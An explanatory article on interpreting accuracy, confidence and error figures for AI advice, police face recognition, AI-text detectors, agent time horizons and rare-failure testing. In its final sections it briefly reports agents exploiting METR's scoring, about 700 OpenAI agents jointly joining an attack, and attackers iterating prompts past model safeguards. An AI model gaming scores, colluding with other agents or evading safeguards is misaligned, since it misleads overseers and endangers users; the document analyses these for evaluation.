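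Fregosi and colleagues gave people AI advice on 20 puzzles, with a label showing the AI's confidence in each answer. On eight puzzles, which they call calibrated, the label showed high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was backwards, and on the other five it was medium. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

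The confidence label led people to accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. When they had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they were much more likely to switch if the AI's confidence was high than if it was low. When they had a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they usually accepted it if the AI's confidence was high and usually rejected it if it was low. They also rated the AI's help as more useful when its confidence was high, with an average of 2.48 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.87 when it was low. Whether the label fitted the answer made less difference, moving the average only from 2.09 to 2.21.

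The difference between 20 points and 2 is probably larger than any real system would produce. The confidence labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly on the eight calibrated puzzles and were exactly reversed on the seven miscalibrated ones. The experiment therefore varied discrimination more than calibration, since an overconfident model usually still has somewhat higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty or practice could have affected the result.

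This helps to explain an apparent conflict with earlier research, in which an AI's exaggerated confidence improved people's decisions. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* reports that people tended to ignore an AI's advice when it sounded unsure, even if the AI had more reason to be confident than they did. An AI that overstated its confidence could therefore help them more than a well-calibrated one. The weighting curve suggests that this is because people underweight high stated probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures for gambles, an AI would have to state about 95 percent for people to give it the weight that 80 percent deserves.

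An AI's confidence figures can be exaggerated in this way and still be higher for its better answers. The labels in the puzzle experiment did not keep that order, so the two findings are compatible. Even so, anyone who takes exaggerated figures at face value will rely on the AI too much. Fregosi and colleagues consider this risky in medicine and other work where mistakes are serious.

How well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time, and one AI is right 80 percent of the time but equally confident in every answer. The person does best by always following it, and is then right 80 percent of the time. A second AI is right only 70 percent of the time, but its confidence is high whenever it is right and low whenever it is wrong. If the person follows its confident answers and uses their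 own judgment for the rest, they will be right 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 88 percent of the time, assuming they are as accurate on those remaining cases as on others. No real AI separates its answers so cleanly, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that people can make better decisions with an AI whose confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

### When the condition is rare

In all of these experiments, people could use the AI's advice without thinking about base rates. Vicente and Matute called their invented disease rare, but half of the samples had it, and the colour of the cells determined each diagnosis. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) made base rates part of the task. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide whether patients with vague symptoms had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions gave the base rates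 in words, describing the cold as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

Each person judged 60 patients with the help of one model and 60 with another, answering before and after seeing the model's advice. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and the other on data in which 90 percent of the cases were dengue, as might happen if a developer collected them during an outbreak. This unbalanced model was 95 percent accurate on its training data, but always answering "dengue" would have scored 90 percent there. On a test set with equal numbers of each disease, its accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 82 percent for the balanced model.

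Participants saw none of these figures. The researchers also chose the cases so that each model was right on exactly half, which left the pattern of errors as the main difference. The study's regression results imply roughly the following numbers of dengue diagnoses:

| Model | Dengue diagnoses per 100 colds, before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 63 | 50 |
| Unbalanced | 70 | 110 |

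The balanced model's advice made people choose dengue less often, while the unbalanced model's advice made them choose it more often. As the session went on, people using the unbalanced model also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice, so they seem to have picked up its tendency. Von Felten and colleagues describe this as AI and human bias reinforcing each other, though they accept that people may simply have drifted towards whatever answer they kept seeing.

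von Felten and colleagues conclude that people did not neglect the base rate of dengue before the advice, because they chose it significantly less often than the cold. That is a lenient standard. If nearly everyone catches colds and only a handful of people catch dengue, vague symptoms can't justify 63 diagnoses of dengue for every 100 colds. By Bayes' rule, the symptoms would have to be many thousands of times likelier with dengue than with a cold. The design may have encouraged the error, however. Even the balanced set of cases contained the three diseases in roughly equal numbers, so anyone who fully believed the instructions would have missed all the patients with dengue.

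The unbalanced model shifted people's diagnoses towards dengue, but they made little use of its correct advice. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer only 12 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the balanced model. They still relied on it too much when it was wrong, giving up their own correct answers 25 percent of the time. Von Felten and colleagues suggest many participants noticed that the model favoured dengue and began ignoring its advice, even when it was correct.

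#### Two different mistakes

Someone can give an AI's accuracy figure too little weight and still misunderstand what it means. In the million-case example, a cautious user might discount the detector's 99 percent accuracy to 91 percent, as in the gambling curve, and treat a flag as 91 percent likely to be right. Only about 1 percent of flags are right, so the user still trusts them far too much. The same user would trust an all-clear too little, since more than 99.99 percent of those are right.

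Advising users to trust AI less would therefore make them slightly less wrong about flags but more wrong about all-clears. It wouldn't fix the underlying problem, which is that one accuracy figure can't describe both.

The experiments on stated accuracy tested the first mistake by measuring how much weight people give a figure or how often they follow the AI's advice. The evidence for the second mistake comes mainly from studies of how doctors interpret test results. We can reasonably expect people to make the same error with AI detectors, because the arithmetic and the wording are so similar. To test this directly, researchers would give people an AI's accuracy, a low base rate and a flagged case, then ask how likely the flag is to be right and what they would do about it. Von Felten and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that a diagnosis was right, but left those answers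 out of the published analysis.

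## What have such figures meant in policing and in schools?

More than 99 percent of the alerts in London's recent police face recognition deployments were correct, even though few of the people who pass the cameras are wanted, because the system hardly ever flagged the wrong person. Detectors of AI-written text wrongly flag human writing at a much higher rate, but most of their flags can still be correct because the share of students who use AI is much larger than the share of passers-by who are wanted.

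### Ten errors, two percentages

Live face recognition compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. It gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts nearby officers when a score exceeds a threshold. Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned 3,147,436 faces this way and received 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false.

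The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 percent, which is the 10 false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 0.48 percent, about 1,500 times as much. The smaller figure is nearly the false positive rate, since almost nobody in the crowd was on the watchlist, and a passer-by can read it as the chance of being flagged by mistake. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the larger figure, which corresponds to a precision of 99.5 percent.

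Police in Western Australia ran a similar trial from June to October 2026. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports "9 incorrect alerts (0.00065%)". That percentage is correct, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of alerts that were wrong. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) correctly gives that share as about 3.1 percent.

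| | London, 2024–25 | Western Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| False alerts | 10 | 9 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.00065% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.48% | 3.1% |
| Faces scanned per correct alert | about 1,500 | about 4,900 |

An Australian alert was more than six times as likely to be false as a London one. False alerts per face were twice as common in Australia, but that difference could be chance because there were only 9 and 10 errors to compare. Correct alerts per face were about a third as common in Australia, a difference too large to be chance. The type of crowd matters a good deal. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the cameras raised only 15 alerts from 223,749 faces.

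Percentages this small are also easy to misprint. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Met's table of every deployment, gives a false alert rate of 0.00008 percent for a day in Uxbridge with one false alert among 12,308 faces. The correct figure is 0.008 percent, a hundred times higher. Someone apparently added a percent sign to the proportion without multiplying it by 100.

### A warning that assumed the wrong error rate

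Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, warned that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would produce a huge number of false alerts if police scanned 100,000 commuters. The arithmetic is sound, since a system that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of passers-by would raise about 100 false alerts in that crowd. Over the whole Western Australian trial, it would have raised about 1,380, and only 17 percent of its alerts would have been correct. The police got nine false alerts because their system's false positive rate was about 150 times lower than 0.1 percent.

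Officials have planned for error rates as high as the one in the warning. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for immigration*, a trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 had a target false alert rate of 0.1 percent. It scanned about 7,500 faces and raised no false alerts, though the target would have allowed seven or eight. If the Met's cameras had performed no better than that target, they would have raised about 3,150 false alerts alongside their 2,067 correct ones, so most alerts would have been false.

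The base-rate argument applies against a system only if its false positive rate is high compared with the base rate. In London, at least one face in 1,500 belonged to somebody on the watchlist, and the system wrongly flagged about one in 315,000. Watchlisted faces were therefore some 200 times as common as false alerts, so nearly every alert could be correct.

### What the police count as correct

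A correct alert means that the person was on the watchlist, not necessarily that they were wanted for arrest. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Met's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, fewer than one for every two alerts. Watchlists also include people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are obeying court conditions. In Western Australia, police identified 146 registered sex offenders from the 292 alerts. They also reported 122 arrests, but EconoTimes notes that they didn't say how many followed directly from an alert.

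Measured by how often an alert leads to an arrest, the Met's figure is therefore 46 percent, not 99.5. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch made this objection in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, saying that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Her objection concerns who belongs on a watchlist, not whether the software confused one face with another.

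The Met's 2026 table, which runs to mid-October, lists about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, or 0.6 percent of alerts. It also lists about 50 alerts as both "true" and "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never established who the person was. Even if all of those were wrong, false alerts would still be only 2.3 percent of alerts.

### Two pilots with one false alert each

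From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and that there were 173 arrests and one false alert.

The British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at London stations in February 2026. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. By the end of July they had scanned over half a million faces, with no further alerts. *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations Nets Zero* (McKay, 2026) cites the Guardian's report that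 the 18 deployments had cost about £321,000 and taken nearly 100 hours of officers' time.

The two false positive rates are almost the same, about 1 in 470,000 and 1 in 500,000. Yet if each Croydon arrest came from a separate alert, more than 99 percent of the alerts there were correct, while none of the alerts at the stations were. By Bayes' rule, the same detector can have very different precision in two crowds if one contains many more people on the watchlist.

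One wrong alert is too few to establish the railway system's precision, but the lack of correct alerts is much stronger evidence that something was different. The Met's table lists 12 deployments at North End in Croydon between January and March, with about 160 correct alerts from 262,000 faces. At that rate, half a million faces should have produced about 300 correct alerts.

Other results from the Met cast doubt on the obvious explanation, that few wanted people use the stations. In 2026, eight Met deployments on streets around four major railway stations (King's Cross, Paddington, Waterloo and London Bridge) raised 42 alerts from about 120,000 faces, and the Met marked only one as false. At that rate, half a million faces would have produced about 170 correct alerts. The people on the streets outside a station differ from those on its concourse, but a difference that large would be surprising.

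The watchlist may explain some of the gap. A person counts as a real case only if their picture is on the list, so the police partly set the base rate when they choose whom to include. The British Transport Police say their list contains people wanted by police and the courts, and people under court orders. If it is much shorter than the Met's, it would produce far fewer alerts. The station cameras may also have failed to recognise people who were on the list. The software is unlikely to be the cause, since the transport police use NeoFace M40, an NEC algorithm that the Met had helped to get independently tested.

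In August, British Transport Police extended the trial to November and moved some deployments to the Underground, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* (2026). A spokesperson said officers had made other arrests during the deployments, for offences such as assault and theft, but that these did not result directly from an alert.

#### The people nobody flagged

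The figures from both pilots leave out the wanted people who walked past without an alert. The Met's 2,067 correct alerts in 2024–25 could have come from a system that caught 90 percent of the people on the watchlist who walked past and missed about 230, or from one that caught half and missed another 2,067. The precision and the false positive rate would be the same in both cases.

Police can measure sensitivity only by testing the system with people they know are on the watchlist. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* describes how a force adds its own officers or staff to a separate watchlist, has them walk past the cameras, and counts how often the system raises an alert. At a railway station, such a test would show whether the cameras were missing people or there was hardly anyone to find. The College advises forces not to concentrate too much on raising sensitivity, because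 that may produce too many false alerts.

### Oxford Circus, 2020 and 2026

The warning about false alerts used to apply much more strongly to the Met. In February 2020 its cameras scanned about 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. That false positive rate, about 0.08 percent, would look excellent in most uses of AI, but it is about 250 times the rate of 2024–25.

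The Met returned to Oxford Circus four times between February and September 2026. The cameras scanned about 152,000 faces and raised 38 alerts, none of which the Met recorded as false. At the 2020 error rate, they would have raised more than 120 false alerts.

Better software is probably the main reason. POST reports that the National Physical Laboratory, which tests measuring equipment for the UK, found a "substantial improvement" in the accuracy of British systems in 2023 compared with earlier years. The laboratory also recommended a threshold to keep false positives low, and the Met used the same setting of 0.64 at every deployment in 2026. The published counts don't show how much the threshold contributed to the improvement, or how many more wanted people it causes the system to miss.

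South Wales went through a similar change. When its police first used the technology at a major event, the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts were wrong. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* describes a steep fall in incorrect alerts since then. Essex Police use software from a different company, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports one wrong alert out of 61.

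The software's error rate is far lower per comparison than per face, because it compares each passing face with every entry on a watchlist. The Met's watchlists in 2026 held around 18,000 entries, and its 17 false alerts came from more than 80 billion comparisons, or one error in about 5 billion. A force that doubled its watchlist could expect roughly twice as many false alerts, because each innocent passer-by would have more chances of resembling somebody on it. It might also find more wanted people, in which case the precision need not fall.

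### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the 10 people the Met's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black. According to the BBC, the force said that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalances were not statistically significant.

Ten people is certainly a small sample, but whether chance could explain the result depends on who walked past the cameras. If the system were equally likely to flag anyone by mistake, the chance that at least eight of 10 false alerts would involve black people is:

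| Share of passers-by who were black | Chance of eight or more out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (their share of London's population in 2021) | about 1 in 260,000 |
| 30% | about 1 in 600 |
| 50% | about 1 in 18 |

The Met mostly sends its cameras to crime hotspots, where the share of black passers-by may be well above London's average. But by this test, the result would fall short of statistical significance only if about half of the passers-by were black. The Met may have compared the groups in some other way. The software could be worse at telling black faces apart, but the watchlist could also cause an imbalance. If black people are overrepresented on it, black passers-by will have more lookalikes there, even if the software is equally good with every group.

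The risk to an individual was small either way. The Met says officers did not stop four of the 10 people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of them. A short stop can still be distressing. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras misidentified in February 2024, told the BBC the stop had been "intimidating" and "aggressive". Thompson and Big Brother Watch took the Met to court over its use of the technology and lost.

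These low error rates don't apply to other kinds of face recognition. British police also search databases for a suspect's face after a crime, often using a poor image from a security camera. According to POST, an algorithm commonly used for these searches produced more false positives for black and Asian faces in 2025 tests. POST also reports that the technology contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

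### Detectors of AI-written text

An officer can usually settle a face recognition alert within minutes by asking who the person is. A teacher whose software flags an essay has no similar way to find out who wrote it, so schools can't count their false alarms as the police do. They have to rely on error rates that other people measured on essays of known origin.

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, added an AI detector in April 2023. The company said the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of human-written documents, counting a document as flagged if the detector attributed more than 20 percent of its text to AI. It later said the detector wrongly marked about 4 percent of human-written sentences. As with the face recognition figures, the two error rates differ because they count different things. Turnitin also said the detector might miss about 15 percent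 of AI-written text, which the company accepted to keep false alarms down.

Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and reasoned that a false positive rate of 1 percent would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. The calculation assumes that students wrote all 75,000 papers themselves, which is reasonable for 2022 because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. The figure shows how many honest students a detector could put under suspicion, which may be reason enough not to use it. It doesn't show what share of flagged papers students wrote themselves, because that also depends on how many students use AI.

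Detectors differ too much for one error rate to describe them all. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing, a likelihood ratio of about 3. It withdrew the detector six months later. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages of many lengths and kinds. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, even on very short passages and on text that other software had reworded to avoid detection. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5 percent or less without becoming much worse at catching AI text. The open-source detector did worse than the commercial ones. These results may not apply to an essay that a student drafted and an AI then polished, where people may disagree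 about whether it counts as AI-written.

#### Uneven errors

An average error rate can hide a much higher one for some writers. The best-known evidence is *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), in which Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written, and about a fifth were flagged by all seven. The same detectors made few mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

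The likely cause is that many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording. Language models tend to choose likely words, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged only about 12 percent of them. The study was small, did not include Turnitin, and tested detectors that are now several years old. A school would need the false positive rate for its own students, which a maker's overall figure doesn't provide.

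### A class of 400 essays

Suppose a large university class hands in 400 essays, and a detector catches 85 percent of the AI-written ones. The table shows the detector's results if 5 percent of the essays are AI-written and if half are, each with false positive rates of 1 percent and 10 percent. A detector might have the higher rate with writers it handles badly.

| Share written by AI | False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
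|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 17 | 4 | 82% |
| 5% | 10% | 17 | 38 | 31% |
| 50% | 1% | 170 | 2 | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 170 | 20 | 89% |

A false positive rate of 1 percent is about 3,000 times the Met's. In the London crowds, it would have produced about 31,000 false alerts a year, and only 6 percent of all alerts would have been correct. In the class, most flags are right at the same rate, even if only one essay in 20 is AI-written. But if the rate is 10 percent and few students use AI, more than two-thirds of the flagged students are innocent.

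As AI use rises, an unflagged essay is more likely to be AI-written. Suppose a detector checks 400 essays, misses 15 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If 5 percent of the essays are AI-written, it misses three, which is less than 1 percent of the essays it clears. If half are AI-written, it misses 30, or about 13 percent of those it clears.

The teacher doesn't know how many students used AI, but the number of flags gives a clue. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector would flag about 21 of the 400 essays if 5 percent were AI-written, and about 172 if half were. Only four flags would be no evidence that anyone had cheated, because the detector would flag about four essays even if all 400 students were honest.

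## How many failures does 99.99 percent leave, and how can such a figure be established?

A system that gets 99.99 percent of its actions right will fail about 100,000 times in a billion actions. To demonstrate that level of reliability by testing, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. Even then, the result may not hold for unfamiliar situations, deliberate attacks, or many copies of the system working at once.

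### Counts and chains

The expected number of failures is the number of actions multiplied by the failure rate, which is one minus the success rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models in public use process billions of queries a day, while developers typically test them on hundreds or thousands. If a model fails once in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries will show no failures about 90 percent of the time, but a billion queries will produce about 100,000 failures.

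Many jobs for AI agents take several steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k steps succeed is pᵏ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | about 1 in 5 billion | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | practically never |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
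| 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |

The figure of 37 percent appears twice because both chains are just long enough to contain one failure on average. Some runs of each chain will contain two or three failures, and about 37 percent will contain none.

Independence means that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at the next. Real failures often cluster. Suppose an agent fails at 20 percent of steps because one job in five is too hard for it and every step of that job goes wrong. It would finish 80 percent of ten-step jobs, compared with 11 percent if its failures were independent. Clustering doesn't change the total of 100,000 failures in a billion actions, but it changes when they happen. Independent failures would arrive at a nearly steady rate, while clustered ones could be absent for weeks and then affect thousands of users in an afternoon.

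Checks and retries can raise the chance of completing a chain of steps above what the success rate of a single attempt implies. Suppose each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, a checker catches 90 percent of failures, and the agent gets one more attempt at any step the checker rejects. The failure rate per step falls from 20 percent to 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 5.6 percent, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 11 to 56 percent. With unlimited retries, that chance would reach only 78 percent, because the checker still misses some failures. These figures assume that the checker never rejects good work, that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and that the agent can undo a failed step, which it can't do if it has emailed the wrong customer.

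### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how reliably agents complete whole tasks. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying professionals to attempt them. For each agent, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, which the agent usually works through several times faster.

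The 50 percent horizon of an agent running on GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long and had to guess how long many of them take humans. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave no 80 percent horizon, and Metavert could not list both horizons for any newer leading model.

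The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent one. In METR's first measurements, in 2025, it was about a fifth as long. METR's curve can be written as

odds of success = (H ÷ t)ˢ

where H is the 50 percent horizon, t is the length of the task and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80 percent horizon that is a fifth of H gives an s of about 0.86. The table extends this curve to higher success rates for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. For comparison, the last column assumes that the agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute's worth of human work, like a long chain of independent steps.

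| Success rate | Longest task on METR's type of curve | Longest task with a constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.99% | 1 second | 6 seconds |

The bottom rows are extrapolations rather than measurements. They depend almost entirely on the shape of a curve fitted to much longer tasks, and the two curves differ by a factor of three at 99 percent. METR says it publishes no 99 percent horizon because this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The table still shows why an agent that completes half of all day-long tasks may be unable to complete a short one with near certainty.

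Even the 50 and 80 percent figures depend a good deal on the method. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The true curve must therefore be much flatter than METR's around the table's 99 percent horizon.

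Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. METR (2026) expects them to make 80 percent horizons too short and the best models' 50 percent horizons too long. One correction would cut those 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and a blogger's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), finds that allowing for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warns that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

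#### Success rates at work

Benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how often an agent completes the work people actually give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
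|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On the type of curve METR uses, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 77 percent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents had improved quickly but were still well below that in October. The averages also obscure large differences between kinds of work. The estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

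The gap seems to be larger at 80 percent success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For the same models, the extrapolated 80 percent horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that the companies' horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam reconstructed the extrapolated horizons from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses.

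METR's own account of its tasks would lead us to expect a gap in this direction. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. Agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole. Epoch AI, a research group, had a similar result when it gave six models its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them led Epoch's index of capabilities.

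### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, since a system that fails once in a million trials will usually pass a thousand. If the failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely, so the highest rate still allowed satisfies

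(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a disaster can rule out only a risk above about 3 percent.

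A success rate of 99.99 percent means a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so supporting it takes about 30,000 clean trials. If the system fails during the test, the requirement rises:

| Failures seen in the test | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to support 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 105,000 |

After fixing whatever failed, a developer would need to test the system on new cases. If it passed the same 30,000 cases, that would be partly because the developer had adapted it to them.

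Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report released with the model in November 2025, reports that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in a test. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 percent, or 20,000 harmful answers per million such requests. A model that complied with 1 percent of such requests would get a perfect score on this test about 22 percent of the time. The result shows that the model refuses most such requests, which may be all the test was meant to establish.

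Larger tests can support much stronger claims. The face recognition trial at Holyhead, which raised no false alerts from about 7,500 faces, supports a false alert rate below 0.04 percent, well under its target of 0.1 percent.

The limits are much looser for single tasks. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent (by the exact formula, since the rule of three is too rough for so few trials). An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on a task would pass all six runs about a quarter of the time. So when METR reports that an agent always succeeds at a third of the tasks of some length, that third includes some tasks on which the agent would sometimes fail.

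### How a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will face. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are in a language that the test left out, and the system fails on 5 percent of those. Those failures alone amount to 1 in 2,000 requests, five times the limit that 30,000 failure-free trials appeared to establish. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. A change in the base rate can make a detector's calibration inaccurate in much the same way.

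If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an ordinary user will rarely come across one, but an attacker who tries 30,000 random prompts has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Attackers also choose prompts deliberately. They can learn from each failure to search faster, and they can reuse or share a prompt that works. The failure rate for their later requests could then be close to 100 percent, even though the average over random prompts is still 0.01 percent.

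Mistakes in a test matter more as the claimed failure rate gets smaller. If 1 in 1,000 answers in the answer key is wrong, a perfect system will seem to fail about 30 times in 30,000 trials, and the developer can't show that it is 99.99 percent reliable. Recording a failure as a success is more dangerous. If a grader notices only half of all failures, n trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 6 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate because agents had exploited the scoring. Removing 16 percent of the successes would reduce a recorded success rate of 50 percent to 42 percent.

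The trials may also be less independent than they look. A developer could reach 30,000 by running each of 300 tasks 100 times, but an agent that passes a task once will tend to pass it again. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent trials that such a test is worth:

effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of repetitions of each task, and r is the correlation between their results. With 100 repetitions and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 runs give about as much information as 600 independent runs. The limit on the failure rate therefore rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent.

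Failures can also be linked in use, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and can influence one another. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's August 2026 report found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had joined one attack. A failure rate measured on agents working separately can't predict such events.

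### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to show

To get more information from a small test, Jones and colleagues measured how likely each prompt was to produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A single answer from a model is either harmful or harmless, so 1,000 harmless answers don't show how close the model came to giving a harmful one. Some prompts that a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

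The danger lies mostly in the few worst prompts, and more prompts mean worse extremes. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they use a few decades of river records to estimate the largest flood in a thousand years. Jones and colleagues borrowed from the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, their method assumes that for large n

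−log Q(n) = c ÷ nᵃ

with c and a estimated from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has one chance in a million of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has one chance in 10,000. The power of ten has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula assumes that it falls by another third each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

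| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

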